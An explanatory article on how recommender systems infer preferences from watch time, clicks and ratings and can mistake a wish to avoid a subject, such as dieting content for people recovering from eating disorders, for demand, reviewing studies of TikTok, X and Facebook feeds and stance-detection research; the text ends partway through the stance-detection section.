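# When systems mistake interest in avoiding something for wanting it

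## How systems infer wants from behaviour, and where the direction gets lost

Recommender systems choose which videos, posts, products or adverts each person sees on a digital platform. Most use a preference model, which is trained on behaviour, ratings or text to predict what a person wants. Platforms use these predictions to rank content, and AI assistants can use similar ones to shape their answers. People rarely tell a platform what they want, so the model relies mostly on implicit feedback. This is behaviour that the platform logs, such as watch time, clicks and skips, but that the person did not intend as a judgement of the content.

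Behaviour of this kind is good evidence that a subject holds someone's attention, but much weaker evidence of why. A person recovering from an eating disorder may watch a diet video to the end because the subject still grips them, even though they want it gone from their feed. A person who loves diet videos also watches to the end, so the two log entries look alike. A system that treats both as demand makes a sign error about the first person. It estimates the strength of their interest roughly correctly but treats a wish to avoid the subject as a wish for more of it.

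### From a view to a recommendation

A short-video app, for example, records each video it shows, who saw it, how many seconds they watched, and whether they liked, shared, commented or pressed anything else. Engineers then turn these records into labels that a model can learn from. The simplest label is a yes or no, such as 1 if the person finished the video and 0 if they did not.

The model also represents each person and each video as an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that similar things lie close together. In the simplest designs, it predicts a person's interest in a video by taking the inner product of their two lists, which means multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results. Suppose the first entry happens to track dieting. A person with the list (0.9, 0.1) and a video with the list (0.8, 0.0) then get a score of 0.72. Training sets these numbers by starting from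 arbitrary values and adjusting them, row after row, until the scores come close to the labels.

A large platform has too many videos to fully score each one on every visit, so a quick retrieval step first selects candidates, and a more compute-intensive model then scores and ranks them. The app logs what the person watches, and the platform adds those records to the next round of training data. This creates a feedback loop, because the current ranking determines what evidence the model will have later.

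*Agentic AI* (2026), a paper on platform recommenders and AI agents, describes how the large platforms converged on the same few signals for inferring preference: dwell time, completion rate, shares and comments. These signals are far more plentiful than ratings, avoid the problem that one person's three stars are another's four, and show what people do, which can differ from what they say. But relying on them assumes that behaviour is a useful proxy for what people want, need or value. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) describes this assumption and calls it imperfect, partly because signals logged at high volume over-represent fast, emotional reactions.

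### Topic, sentiment, stance, salience and direction

Several properties of a person's interest are easy to confuse, but they differ in this invented example: "It's wonderful that my gym took down its weight-loss posters, because I thought about them all day and I never want to see another."

| Term | What it describes | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | What the text is about | Weight-loss posters |
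| Sentiment | The positive or negative tone of the wording | Positive ("wonderful") |
| Stance | The position a text takes towards a named target: for, against or neither | Against the posters |
| Topical salience | How strongly the subject holds the person's attention, welcome or not | High ("all day") |
| Direction | Whether the person wants more or less of the subject | Less |

A system that extracted only the topic and its salience from this sentence would rate weight-loss content as a very good match for the writer. Adding sentiment would make the error worse, because the sentence has a warm tone.

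Stance and direction agree here, but they don't always. Someone campaigning against weight-loss advertising is just as firmly against the posters, yet may want to see every news story about them. What a person opposes is therefore often a strong hint about what they want to see, but not proof of it.

### The problem as television engineers met it in 2008

Hu, Koren and Volinsky, in *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets* (2008), gave an early and clear account of how behaviour can fail to show what people want. They were building a recommender for a digital television service by collaborative filtering, which predicts one person's choices from the recorded choices of many. They had four weeks of channel-tuning records from about 300,000 set-top boxes, covering some 17,000 programmes, but no ratings.

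They observed that such data contain no negative feedback. A viewer who did not watch a programme may dislike it, may never have heard of it, or may have been out that evening. They also observed that viewing counts don't measure liking the way ratings do. Five stars indicate more liking than three, but ten viewings need not indicate more liking than one, since a viewer may watch a favourite film once and a series they merely quite like every week. They argued that repeated viewing instead increases confidence that the viewing was no accident.

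Their model separates preference from confidence. Let r be the number of times a person watched a programme, with fractions for partial viewing. The preference p is 1 if r is above zero and 0 otherwise. The confidence c is 1 + αr, and they found that α = 40 worked well. Training then chooses a list of numbers x for each person and y for each programme to minimise the sum of c(p − x·y)² over all person–programme pairs, with a penalty on large entries to prevent overfitting. An error on a high-confidence pair adds more to the sum, so training prioritises accuracy on the programmes each person watched most.

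Separating preference from confidence improved the predictions. Each version was scored by how far down its ranked list the programmes people watched the following week appeared, excluding programmes they had already seen. Random guessing would give 50 percent, and lower is better. Ranking by popularity alone gave 16.46 percent. With 100 numbers describing each viewer and each programme, a model that treated raw viewing counts as preferences scored 13.40 percent, one that used only the yes-or-no preference scored 10.49, and the full model, with confidence, scored 8.56.

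This fails for someone trying to avoid a subject, though, because the preference p can only be 1 or 0, where 0 means no preference, and no value means wanting less. A person who has watched a whole dieting programme five times gets p = 1 with a confidence of 201, compared with a confidence of 1 for a programme they never watched. Each further viewing raises the model's confidence that they like it.

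Hu and colleagues knew that viewing could mislead. They mention gifts, disappointing purchases and viewers asleep in front of the set, and they reduced the weight of programmes that ran on after the last change of channel, halving it for the third programme and removing nearly all of it by the fifth. Relying on repeated viewing is a sensible guard against such accidents, but it doesn't help when the cause of the viewing persists, as a preoccupation does. They also expected most negative feedback to be about programmes a person did not watch, whereas an avoider's negative feelings are about programmes they did watch.

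Later researchers refined the confidence score. *Uncertainty in Repeated Implicit Feedback as a Measure of Reliability* (2025) reviews some of that work and treats the question as one of noise, meaning how faithfully a click or a viewing reflects a true preference. A better estimate of noise improves the confidence score, but the score still doesn't show whether the person wants the item or wants to avoid it.

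### The log

Systems first lose the direction of a person's interest when they log behaviour as seconds watched or counts of clicks and comments. None of these can be negative, whatever the person's motive.

People may watch unwanted videos for as long as they watch others. In data from the Chinese video app Kuaishou, De Toni, Purificato and colleagues (2025), in *You Don't Bring Me Flowers*, found the same distribution of watch time for videos that people reported and videos they did not. People's behaviour can also differ from their wishes when they don't dislike the subject. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare the platform to a host who keeps refilling the bowl of potato chips for a guest who wishes they could stop eating.

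A platform can log more than attention. When a user presses "Not interested", the app records explicit negative feedback. But if engineers build the training labels from completions alone, the labels leave out the fact that the user rejected the item.

### The embedding

Even if the log contained a faint trace of whether someone wanted a thing or wanted to avoid it, the embedding could still blur that trace. The embedding places items by who watched them or by what words they contain, and supporters and opponents of a thing watch some of the same items and use some of the same words.

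In an invented example, one video promotes a crash diet and another warns against it. Each has eight viewers who watched it in full, and six people watched both, some because they are dieting and some because they are trying to stop. A standard measure of similarity, which Hu and colleagues used in one of their comparison models, is the cosine, which here is the number of shared viewers divided by the square root of the product of the two audience sizes. For the two diet videos it is 6/√(8 × 8), or 0.75. A gardening video with eight viewers, one of whom also watched the crash-diet video, has a similarity to it of only 0.125. The two diet videos are therefore close neighbours, and a system that retrieves neighbours will offer either one to anybody who watched the other.

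Text embeddings have a similar problem, since a post praising a diet and a post attacking it share most of their vocabulary. Researchers can measure this problem as stance error, the share of retrieved texts that match the requested topic but take the opposite stance.

Embeddings can still represent direction. In the earlier example, a person whose dieting entry was −0.9 instead of 0.9 would score −0.72 on the diet video, which would then rank at the bottom. But training on completions doesn't push that entry below zero, because an avoider's labels are full of ones, and a positive entry reproduces those ones best.

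### The objective

Rankers sort items by a single number, which platforms usually build from several predictions. *ReAlign* (2026), a design for ordering recommendations, uses a shared network that feeds a separate output, or head, for each type of engagement, such as clicks, watch time, likes and shares. A weighted sum of the heads gives the item's value. During training, each head's loss also gets a learned weight, which falls as the head's errors grow. This favours engagement that the model can predict well. An avoider's engagement may be easy to predict, so the adjustment does not penalise it.

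According to the notes to its published code, X (formerly Twitter) similarly uses a model to predict the probability of each kind of engagement with a post, then ranks posts by a weighted combination of those probabilities. The formula has no term for the reason behind a reply, so an angry correction and a delighted thank-you raise the predicted chance of a reply equally.

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, measured how this can affect a feed. In September and October 2024, they had 715 US users of X install a browser extension that collected posts from the accounts they followed and from the "For You" feed, which the algorithm ranks. The researchers labelled the posts for 19 basic human values, such as tradition and caring, and compared them with the users' stated values using a rank correlation, which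 is 1 when two orderings match and −1 when one reverses the other. The values in posts from followed accounts had a moderate positive correlation with users' stated values (0.30), while the values the algorithm amplified had a slight negative correlation (−0.15).

How well engagement reflects people's stated values seems to depend a good deal on its type. Likes agreed with those values (0.25 for Democrats, 0.22 for Republicans), reposts agreed more strongly (0.41 and 0.28), and replies hardly agreed at all (−0.07 and 0.06). Yet code the company published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Michael Bernstein, the study's senior researcher, said in Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) that people engage out of both agreement and anger, and that platforms "misinterpret it all as a kind of desire for more".

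The figures on replies call for some caution because they seem to rest on only about 65 replies, 6.8 percent of the 961 engagement events collected from 149 people. Some people also enjoy an argument, so they may not want fewer posts that clash with their values. The study's main comparison looks better supported for Democrats than for Republicans. In a replication, the correlation between stated and amplified values was −0.20 for Democrats and 0.04 for Republicans.

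X's objective does include some terms that depend on direction. According to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*, the model also predicts whether a person will press "Not interested", mute, block or report, and these predictions enter the sum with negative weights. The 2023 code already gave predicted negative feedback a high weight, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm*. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, his own reading of the public code in December 2026, X user Peter Mick puts the weight of "Not interested" at −55.72, against 0.708 for a like.

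This large weight multiplies a predicted probability, so its effect can still be small. If the model predicts a 1 percent chance that someone will press the button, the post loses 0.56 points, less than one certain like would add. The negative term protects an avoider only to the extent that the model correctly predicts that this person is likely to refuse posts on this subject.

### A constructed example

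A small model with invented numbers illustrates why more viewing data does not reveal whether a person wants a video's subject or wants to avoid it. Let the chance that the person finishes the video be the logistic function of (−2 + 1.2s), where s is the subject's salience for that person. The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns any number z into a probability between 0 and 1. The formula includes salience but not the direction of the person's interest.

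| Person | Salience of dieting (s) | Wants | −2 + 1.2s | Chance of finishing a diet video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enthusiast | 2 | More | 0.4 | 0.60 |
| Avoider | 2 | Less | 0.4 | 0.60 |
| Indifferent person | 0 | Neither | −2.0 | 0.12 |

A model that ranks by the chance of finishing gives the avoider and the enthusiast the same score, five times that of the indifferent person. The avoider would be better off if the app treated them as someone with no interest in dieting.

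The prediction is also correct, because the avoider does finish 60 percent of the diet videos. An engineer who checks the model against next week's log will find nothing wrong with it. Hu and colleagues made a related point about their own tests, noting that the standard set-up checks how well a model predicts future behaviour, which is not a recommender's purpose.

A longer log would not help distinguish the two people. Suppose the app has shown a person n diet videos and they finished k of them. Any particular record with those totals has probability 0.6^k × 0.4^(n−k) for both the enthusiast and the avoider. Under Bayes' rule, we multiply the prior odds by the ratio of these two probabilities, which is 1 for any n and k. If nine in ten people with this salience want diet videos and one in ten wants to avoid them, the odds that a given person wants them stay at 9 to 1 however many videos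 the app shows.

Extra data make the model's estimate of salience more precise but provide no information about direction. The standard error of the estimated finishing rate falls from about 15 percentage points after 10 videos to about 1.5 after 1,000.

Completion rate alone does not identify avoiders, even if they behave a little differently from enthusiasts, as they probably do. An avoider might finish 55 percent of diet videos instead of 60, but an enthusiast with a salience of 1.83 would also finish 55 percent. The log records only one rate, which depends on two unknowns, direction and salience. Adding clicks and rewatches helps only if at least one signal responds to direction in a way that a change in salience could not produce.

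A deliberate refusal is a signal of that sort. Suppose the avoider presses "Not interested" on 2 percent of diet videos and the enthusiast on 0.1 percent, mostly by accident. Two presses in 100 videos are then about 61 times as probable from the avoider as from the enthusiast. With the same starting odds of 9 to 1 in favour of an enthusiast, those two presses raise the probability that this person is an avoider from 10 percent to about 87 percent, a change that ten thousand viewings could not produce.

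By the same arithmetic, about 13 percent of avoiders would press nothing in 100 videos, and their estimated probability of being avoiders would fall from 10 percent to under 2 percent even though they are avoiders. A model that has learned to use refusals also treats the lack of a refusal as weak evidence that the person is willing to watch.

The loop then magnifies any remaining mistake. Suppose the avoider would like to see gardening videos, with a modest salience of 1, which gives a 0.31 chance of finishing one. The app starts with a feed of ten diet and ten gardening videos, then divides the 20 slots in each new feed in proportion to the videos the person finished last time. On average they finish six diet videos and three gardening videos, so the next feed has about 13 diet videos. The one after that has 16, and the next 18, although the avoider's wishes and habits haven't changed. That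 leaves only about two gardening videos, the only kind they wanted, so the app has few chances to log any interest in gardening. If repeated exposure also raises the salience of dieting from 2 to 2.5, the chance of finishing a diet video rises to 0.73 and diet videos fill the feed faster.

Epstein and colleagues suspect that X has a feedback loop of this kind, in which people reply to posts they object to, the algorithm learns from the replies, and more such posts arrive. Their data are observational, and they say the mechanism still needs a causal test. X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, gives a similar account in 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). He says the company knew that angry replies were causing people to see more of the posts that provoked them, and that the part of the model predicting replies contributed most to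 the problem. The company responded by multiplying the reply prediction by 15 when the post came from a friend, which Bier says cut such content by an order of magnitude. The change relies on a plausible guess that people who reply to their friends mostly want to hear from them again, and the motive for any given reply remains unknown.

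## Recognising the mistake: people in recovery and people who complain

Researchers cannot detect a sign error from a viewing log alone, so they have to add other evidence, such as a diagnosis, an interview, or their own judgement of what each video promotes. Studies of eating disorders, mostly on TikTok, have developed this approach furthest. TikTok's "For You" page is an endless stream of short videos that the platform selects based on each person's past behaviour. Users can download a record of the videos they were shown and give it to researchers.

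### What TikTok delivered and what people liked

*Does TikTok contribute to eating disorders?* (Griffiths, Harris and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1.03 million videos that TikTok delivered over one month to 42 people with eating disorders and 49 healthy controls. About three-quarters of those with eating disorders had anorexia. The researchers modelled how likely each person's feed was to deliver four kinds of video related to eating disorders. A psychotherapist's article, *How Social Media Targets Women With Eating Disorders*, quotes the results.

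| Kind of video | Excess in the feeds of people with eating disorders | Multiple of the controls' level |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance | +146% | 2.5 |
| Dieting | +335% | 4.4 |
| Exercise | +142% | 2.4 |
| Toxic eating disorder videos, similar to "pro-anorexia" | +4,343% | 44 |

DeJong, in *Ask the expert*, gives the last figure as "over 4,000 times more", which is about a hundred times too high. Even 44 times as many videos can be few if the controls saw almost none.

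The two groups spent statistically the same amount of time on TikTok, so heavier use does not explain the difference. People with more severe symptoms had feeds that leaned further towards these videos.

Griffiths, Hondrogiannis and Brittain (2026), in *TikTok and Eating Disorders*, report that people with eating disorders were shown far more dieting videos than controls but differed only slightly in active engagement with them. If they received more of these videos simply because they approved of them, we might expect them to press "like" far more readily than controls. Griffiths and colleagues suspect a feedback loop driven by passive signals such as watch time. A separate team, Kruger, Pruscino and colleagues (2026), read the 2024 results in the same way in *Tick‐Tock, the Time Has Come*, a review of 58 studies.

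A sign error would produce this gap between delivery and liking, but so would people hesitating to like videos they are ashamed of watching. A feedback loop can also magnify a small but genuine preference. Nor does a diagnosis establish what someone wants to see, since some of the 42 may have wanted the dieting videos gone while others were looking for them. The study is good evidence that TikTok's feeds vary with people's vulnerability, but weaker evidence that TikTok shows vulnerable people videos they don't want.

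*Instagram shows more 'eating disorder adjacent' content to vulnerable teens* (Reuters, 2025) reports that Meta's own researchers found a similar pattern on Instagram. They surveyed 1,149 teenagers and sampled what the app had shown them. Eating disorder adjacent content made up 10.5 percent of what was seen by the 223 who often felt bad about their bodies after using Instagram, compared with 3.3 percent for the rest. Here too, the researchers acknowledged that the direction of cause is unclear. Teenagers who feel bad about their bodies may seek the content out, the content may make them feel worse, or both.

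### Recovery posts and what comes with them

People trying to recover often look for posts about recovery, which helps researchers better tell what these people want. In *Blurring the Boundaries*, Griffiths, Martyn and colleagues (2026) examined both the posts and the feeds they appear in.

To gather the posts, they chose ten popular recovery hashtags and collected the first 25 results for each from a browser that was not logged in. Of these 250 posts, 58.4 percent had recovery-oriented themes, such as challenging guilt about eating, and 50 percent had themes that reinforce the disorder, including before-and-after pictures, calorie counts and romantic portrayals of starvation. Ambivalent or mixed messages appeared in 27.6 percent. The percentages add up to more than 100 because many posts had more than one theme.

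For the feeds, they obtained a month of TikTok data from 42 people who reported a clinical diagnosis, again mostly young women with anorexia. They classified videos by hashtag, using software that also catches deliberate misspellings. The average person received 5,871 videos, including 139 with recovery tags (between four and five a day) and 39 with pro-eating-disorder tags (a little over one a day).

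People who received many videos of one kind also received many of the other. The rank correlation was 0.91 for the number of videos and still 0.81 after controlling for the total TikTok videos each person received. It was 0.77 for the share of each person's feed that each kind made up.

The researchers use the term "algorithmic linkage" for a connection between distinct themes that engage the same user. A recommender that retrieves neighbours would create such a link if many people with eating disorders watch both kinds of video, just as the two invented diet videos became neighbours because they shared viewers.

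The correlations fit that account but don't establish it. They compare one person with another, and the researchers did not examine the order in which videos arrived. Someone more preoccupied with food might search for both kinds, watch both for longer and so receive more of both. The sample is small and may overlap with that of the 2024 study, since the two match in size and in their share of people with anorexia. If so, the studies should not count as independent confirmations.

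The labels are also imprecise. About a quarter of the videos the researchers identified carried both recovery and pro-disorder hashtags. The researchers left these out of the main analysis, and adding them back did not change the pattern. But users choose their own hashtags, and some may use both kinds to reach a larger audience. A video with only a recovery hashtag can still contain a good deal of disordered material, as the 250 posts showed.

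If half of the 139 recovery videos in an average feed had disorder-reinforcing elements, as half of the sampled posts did, that would be about 70 videos, compared with the 39 tagged as pro-disorder. A filter that removed all 39 would leave nearly two-thirds of the combined total. This estimate is rough, since top search results may not resemble what a feed delivers, but it suggests that a platform can't solve the problem by filtering hashtags.

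Griffiths and colleagues found no association between either kind of exposure and the severity of symptoms. With 42 people, they had a good chance of detecting a correlation only if it was moderate to large, about 0.41 or more, so they could easily have missed a smaller benefit or harm. According to the paper, its first author has done paid work for TikTok and unpaid work for Meta, and the study had no outside input.

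### What people in recovery say they want

Interviews give some account of people's wishes, which the feed data lack. In *‘Falling down the rabbit hole’*, Parnell, Hunt and colleagues (2025) analysed interviews in which 17 women in the UK, aged 18 to 25, talked about TikTok. All of them had experienced an eating disorder or disordered eating.

The researchers' theme "View One, See More" covers people who watched a single unhelpful video and then received a stream of them. Another theme, "From Helpful to Unhelpful", covers people who began with something they did want. One woman thought she had liked a video about recovery, and her feed then filled with videos about disordered eating that she couldn't stop. Another said of her feed, "it's either recovery or weight loss now and it's ridiculous". These accounts are the closest to a pure sign error, or at least to a system that identifies the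 subject but not which side of it the user is on.

The theme "Morbid Curiosity" is harder to fit. One participant pressed "not interested" on videos that upset her, but she clicked through to the accounts behind them and said she hated herself for it. Parnell and colleagues suggest that the click may have cancelled out her "not interested". A second participant described almost wanting to seek out such content to feel worse, and a third searched for photographs of people when they were underweight, which she attributed to "the toxic part" of her brain. A fourth said that part of her wanted to stay in her "old unhealthy ways".

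These people wanted the content in one sense and wanted to be free of it in another, so a recommender that showed it to them had not simply reversed their preferences. The designer has to decide which wish the system should serve. There is a reasonable case for serving the one that the person states when calm and would stand by later, particularly where the other is a symptom of illness. But this is a decision about whose judgement counts, and predicting clicks more accurately will not settle it.

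*The complexities and contradictions of online eating disorder content* (Khatwa, Rees and colleagues, 2026) combined 13 interview studies of young people and found a similar mixture. In one study, Instagram users in recovery complained that the platform's algorithms could "misinterpret" them by treating diet content and body-positive content as the same thing. In another, a young woman in recovery said that images of thin people had once reassured her. Another participant had watched videos in which people showed that they could eat and recover, and said, "I just focused on the food and compared myself". In her case, the system could have correctly identified both what she wanted and the videos' message and still done harm.

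*The Paradox of Tik Tok Anti-Pro-Anorexia Videos*, a 2021 case report, describes a more extreme version, in which a girl's feed filled with videos opposing anorexia. Kruger and colleagues report that she said the videos inspired her to restrict her eating. A person who wants to see less of a subject may also need to see fewer arguments against it, so it is not enough for a system to recommend videos that share her stance.

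Researchers at Loughborough, Bristol and Melbourne universities interviewed 31 UK adults who identified as having a current or past eating disorder. Loughborough University's *New research shows social media algorithms can both harm and help people* reports that people who looked for recovery and wellbeing content were repeatedly shown weight-loss and beauty posts. Some felt "bombarded" with dieting and fitness adverts after engaging with material about eating disorders. Others had successfully shaped their feeds by blocking and unfollowing accounts, and valued the supportive posts they found.

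Adverts can also be targeted using data that no longer reflects what a person wants. In *The Distressing Ads That Persist*, Gak, Olojo and Salehi (2022) interviewed people with histories of disordered eating about targeted weight-loss adverts. They trace the harm partly to old personal data that persists and partly to over-simple models of what is relevant to someone. A person who searched for diets two years ago may have wanted them then but be avoiding them now. If the advertiser's profile still lists the interest, the system treats it as a current wish, even though it was right when it logged the search. The same could happen to someone who is giving up alcohol or gambling, but these interviews concern weight-loss and fitness adverts, so we can't tell from them how often it does.

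None of this justifies removing the whole subject from the feeds of everyone who has been ill. In a survey by Beat, a UK eating disorder charity, 77 percent of respondents felt that online spaces could be positive for people with eating disorders.

Interviews are limited evidence about recommenders because people notice the videos that upset them and forget others, and they can only guess why a video appeared. Parnell and colleagues recruited participants through charities and say that these participants' perceptions do not establish how the algorithm works. Still, the interviews show that some people want less of what they watch.

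### Telling a sign error from mixed content and mixed wants

At least three things could explain the observations so far: a sign error, mixed content and mixed wants. With mixed content, the person wants recovery posts and gets them, but the posts contain disordered material. With mixed wants, the person is drawn to the content and also wishes to avoid it. All three can occur in one feed, and they need different fixes, so it helps to be able to tell them apart.

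| Evidence | Sign error | Mixed content | Mixed wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the person says they want, asked repeatedly | Steadily less of the subject | Steadily more recovery support | Answers that shift with mood or the stage of illness |
| What the delivered videos contain, judged by watching them | Plainly the unwanted subject | Support and disordered material in the same video | Either |
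| Deliberate acts | Refusals, with few searches for the subject | Follows and likes for recovery accounts | Both refusals and searches |
| Most useful repair | Use refusals and stated wishes | Label the content, not its hashtags | Let people set limits in advance |

Griffiths and colleagues collected feeds and Parnell and colleagues collected stated wishes, but no study described here collected both from the same people. The most informative next step would be to ask people in recovery what they want more and less of, then record what appears in their feeds over the following month and in what order.

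Tests that start from a chosen post avoid one of the problems, because they don't involve an ambivalent viewer. Golbeck (2025), in *Recommender System-Induced Eating Disorder Relapse*, examined what Pinterest, an image-sharing platform, recommended after someone viewed posts about recovery. According to Griffiths and colleagues' summary, the recommendations included material that reinforces eating disorders. This is better evidence that Pinterest links the two kinds of post than a correlation between feeds, since the recovery post came first. It doesn't show why Pinterest linked them, which could be because of earlier users' ambivalent behaviour, shared vocabulary, or recovery posts that were themselves mixed.

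An older paper, *Community Guidelines and the Language of Eating Disorders on Social Media*, found the same blurring on Pinterest from the opposite starting point. Selecting an image with a pro-thinness slogan brought up suggestions that mixed advice on spotting the signs of anorexia with posts urging readers not to eat.

Other tests provide less evidence about whether viewers want content or want to avoid it than their headline numbers suggest. For *YouTube's Anorexia Algorithm* (2024), the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, analysed 1,000 videos that YouTube recommended in a test of what teenage girls see. One in three was eating disorder content, and almost two in three were either that or weight-loss content. This is a serious safety finding whether or not viewers wanted the videos, so it can't show that YouTube misread a wish to avoid them.

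A test for the sign error would need pairs of accounts that differ only in direction. Both accounts would watch the same dieting videos for the same number of seconds, but one would also refuse each video. Dieting videos might then make up 10 percent of the next 1,000 videos in one feed and 5 percent in the other. If the videos were independent draws, the standard error of that difference would be about 1.2 percentage points, so the gap would be unlikely to be due to chance. Feeds show similar videos in runs, so a researcher would want many pairs. If the two feeds stayed the same, the platform would be ignoring its clearest evidence of direction.

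Scripted accounts show only how a system responds to a refusal. To learn whether real people benefit, a platform could take users who say they want less of a subject, randomly reduce it for half of them, and ask everyone some weeks later whether they would keep the feed they had. People with a settled wish to avoid the subject should mostly welcome the reduction. If many users in the reduced group search for the subject instead, their wants are probably mixed, and the platform should handle this information carefully.

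### Anger, hostile replies and bad reviews

Complaints should be the easier case, since people who complain usually say what they object to. But there is much less evidence that complaining brings people more of what they object to than there is on recovery, and it consists mainly of ranking rules and engineers' accounts. It includes nothing comparable to the month-long feeds from people with eating disorders, and none of the sources below follows a complainer's feed from before the complaint to after it.

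One such piece of evidence is the account of angry replies on X by its former head of product. A better documented one is Facebook's treatment of the angry-face reaction. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, *Washington Post*, 2021) reported that from 2017 Facebook's ranking counted an emoji reaction as five likes, whether it was a heart or an angry face. In September 2020 the company cut the weight of the angry face to zero. Users then saw less misinformation and disturbing content, and their activity did not fall.

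Zero can be the right weight for an angry reaction. Someone who presses the angry face on a report of a local hospital closing is probably angry about the closure and may want every update. Suppose a share q of angry reactions come from people who want more of the subject and the rest come from people who want less. If both wishes are equally strong, the average direction is q − (1 − q), or 2q − 1. This is zero at q = 0.5, and a negative weight makes sense only when q is lower. A platform that assumed all anger meant "less" would make the opposite mistake and hide news from the people who care about it most.

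Hostile comments are ambiguous in the same way. Heike Bartel, one of the researchers behind the TikTok interviews, told LBC that for a feed driven by engagement, "It doesn't really matter whether you approve, whether you're negative or positive". Bartel was describing the mechanism, not reporting a measurement of what happens to people who write angry comments.

An ordinary step in data preparation can turn bad reviews into positive examples for a preference model. *Neural Collaborative Filtering* (He, Liao and colleagues, 2017), an influential paper on recommending with neural networks, used a public set of about a million film ratings. To study learning from implicit feedback, it labelled each pair of person and film 1 if the person had rated the film and 0 if not, so a one-star rating got the same label as a five-star rating. About 16 percent of the ratings in that dataset are one or two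 stars.

The conversion was deliberate and suited the experiment, and it isn't evidence of how any particular shop handles its reviews. But it shows how easily an engineer can lose the direction of an opinion that the customer stated outright. The damage also depends on what the model is predicting. Someone who gives a kettle one star because it leaked doesn't want that kettle again, but they probably still need a kettle. A system has to apply the complaint to that product while still recommending other kettles, because treating the review as a dislike of all kettles would be nearly as unhelpful as recommending the leaking one.

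### Signs that a system is making the mistake

An engineer or auditor can look for the following signs. Any one of them can have an innocent explanation, but several on the same subject justify a proper test.

- The system delivers far more of a subject to one group than to another, while the groups differ little in how readily they like, save or search for it.
- The same people finish videos on a subject and also refuse them, and the amount they receive does not fall after the refusals.
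- Two test accounts with identical viewing get the same feed even though one of them refuses the subject every time.
- Starting from posts against something, such as recovery posts, brings up more posts in favour of it than starting from a neutral post does.
- The training data give a one-star review the same label as a five-star review, or add angry reactions and hostile replies to the same total as friendly ones.
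- Adverts for a product start to appear after someone seeks help to stop using it, or continue long after their last deliberate search for it.
- People say in surveys that they want less of a subject, and the model's estimate of their interest in it keeps rising.
- Prediction accuracy improves on exactly the subjects that draw the most refusals and complaints.
- Reviewers who watch a sample of the delivered videos disagree with the hashtags about which side the videos take. This points to mixed content, which the team should measure before blaming the preference model.
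- People who refuse a subject also search for it by name. This points to mixed wants, and the team should ask them what limits they would choose before changing the feed on their behalf.

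## Telling "for" from "against" in text

Viewing logs can't show whether someone is for or against a subject, but people who write about it often reveal their position. Stance detection is the task of identifying that position automatically from a post, reply, review or caption. The system receives a text and a target, such as "calorie counting", and labels the text as for the target, against it or neither.

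### A text, a target and a label

In *Stance and Sentiment in Tweets*, Mohammad, Sobhani and Kiritchenko (2016) built a dataset, which researchers still use, of tweets about five targets: atheism, climate change as a real concern, the feminist movement, Hillary Clinton and the legalisation of abortion. They removed the hashtags they had used to find the tweets, because these would often have revealed the stance, and asked at least eight people to label each tweet.

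One tweet reads, "The pregnant are more than walking incubators. They have rights too!" Readers can infer that the writer favours legal abortion, although the tweet never mentions it. If the target were the pro-life movement, the right label for the same tweet would be "against". A stance depends on both the text and the target, so a platform that stores one stance per post without a target can't interpret that stance.

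The target can also differ from what the writer is discussing. "Jeb Bush is the only sane candidate in this republican lineup" is an opinion about Bush, but it implies opposition to Donald Trump. Of the tweets against a target, 27 percent expressed an opinion about something else, compared with 5 percent of the tweets in favour. A system that looks only for opinions about the target will miss more opposition than support, and missing opposition is the worse mistake for someone trying to avoid the target.

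The label "neither" usually means that readers can't tell the writer's position. Fewer than 1 percent of the tweets gave evidence that the writer was neutral, so a recommender should store this label as missing evidence, not as indifference.

People disagree about stance too. Mohammad and colleagues set aside the 28 percent of tweets on which fewer than 60 percent of the annotators agreed. Among the 4,163 they kept, average agreement was only 82 percent, so even a very good system will sometimes differ from the labels.

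### Positive words and hostile positions

People had also labeled the same tweets for sentiment, so the researchers could test directly how well sentiment alone predicts stance. Using these human labels avoided errors from automatic sentiment analysis. For each target, the researchers chose whichever conversion from sentiment to stance worked best. They compared this method with a simple classifier that learned from short sequences of words and letters.

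The scores below are each method's F1, averaged over the "for" and "against" labels, with 100 being perfect. F1 combines two measures: how often a method is right when it assigns a label, and what share of the texts that should have that label it finds.

| Method | Average over five targets | Abortion only |
|---|---|---|
| Always choosing the commonest label | 40.1 | 40.3 |
| Perfect knowledge of sentiment | 53.1 | 41.3 |
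| Word and letter sequences | 58.0 | 66.4 |
| Word and letter sequences plus lists of positive and negative words | 56.4 | 61.7 |

On average, sentiment helps somewhat to tell "for" from "against", but for tweets about abortion, even knowing the sentiment perfectly raised the score by only one point. About two-thirds of those tweets used negative language, and people on both sides had reasons to be angry. Adding sentiment lists to the simple classifier made it slightly worse.

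The classifier also had trouble with indirect opinions like the one about Bush. With a feature added for mentions of the target, it scored 62.5 on tweets about the target itself and 37.9 on tweets about something else.

*Zero-Shot Stance Detection* (Allaway and McKeown, 2020) extended the test to 5,634 topics. Its dataset, VAST, has 23,525 pairs of a text and a topic, drawn from reader comments on *New York Times* debates. Each topic typically has only one example, so a model has to handle topics that were not in its training data.

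In the test set, 80 percent of the texts in favour of something had more positive than negative words, but only 41 percent of the texts against something had more negative than positive ones. A rule that equated negative wording with opposition would therefore miss more than half of the opposing texts. For example, recovery posts often reject dieting by praising something else, such as a meal with friends.

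Allaway and McKeown then replaced sentiment words with near-synonyms of the opposite tone, turning "support" into "patronize", for example. The models' scores changed even though the stance labels stayed the same. On opposing texts, the score of a model based on BERT, a language model from 2018, rose from 0.76 to 0.80 when the words became more negative and fell from 0.75 to 0.71 when they became more positive. The swaps were crude, and one turned "terrible" into "tremendous". That could explain the fall but can't easily explain the rise, so the model was probably relying on tone.

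### When the model ignores the target

If stance depends on both the text and the target, hiding the target should greatly lower a model's score. Garg and Caragea (2024) tested this in *Stanceformer* with four of the 2016 targets. BERT's score fell only from 61.3 to 60.1, and the score of BERTweet, a version trained on tweets, fell only from 64.2 to 62.6.

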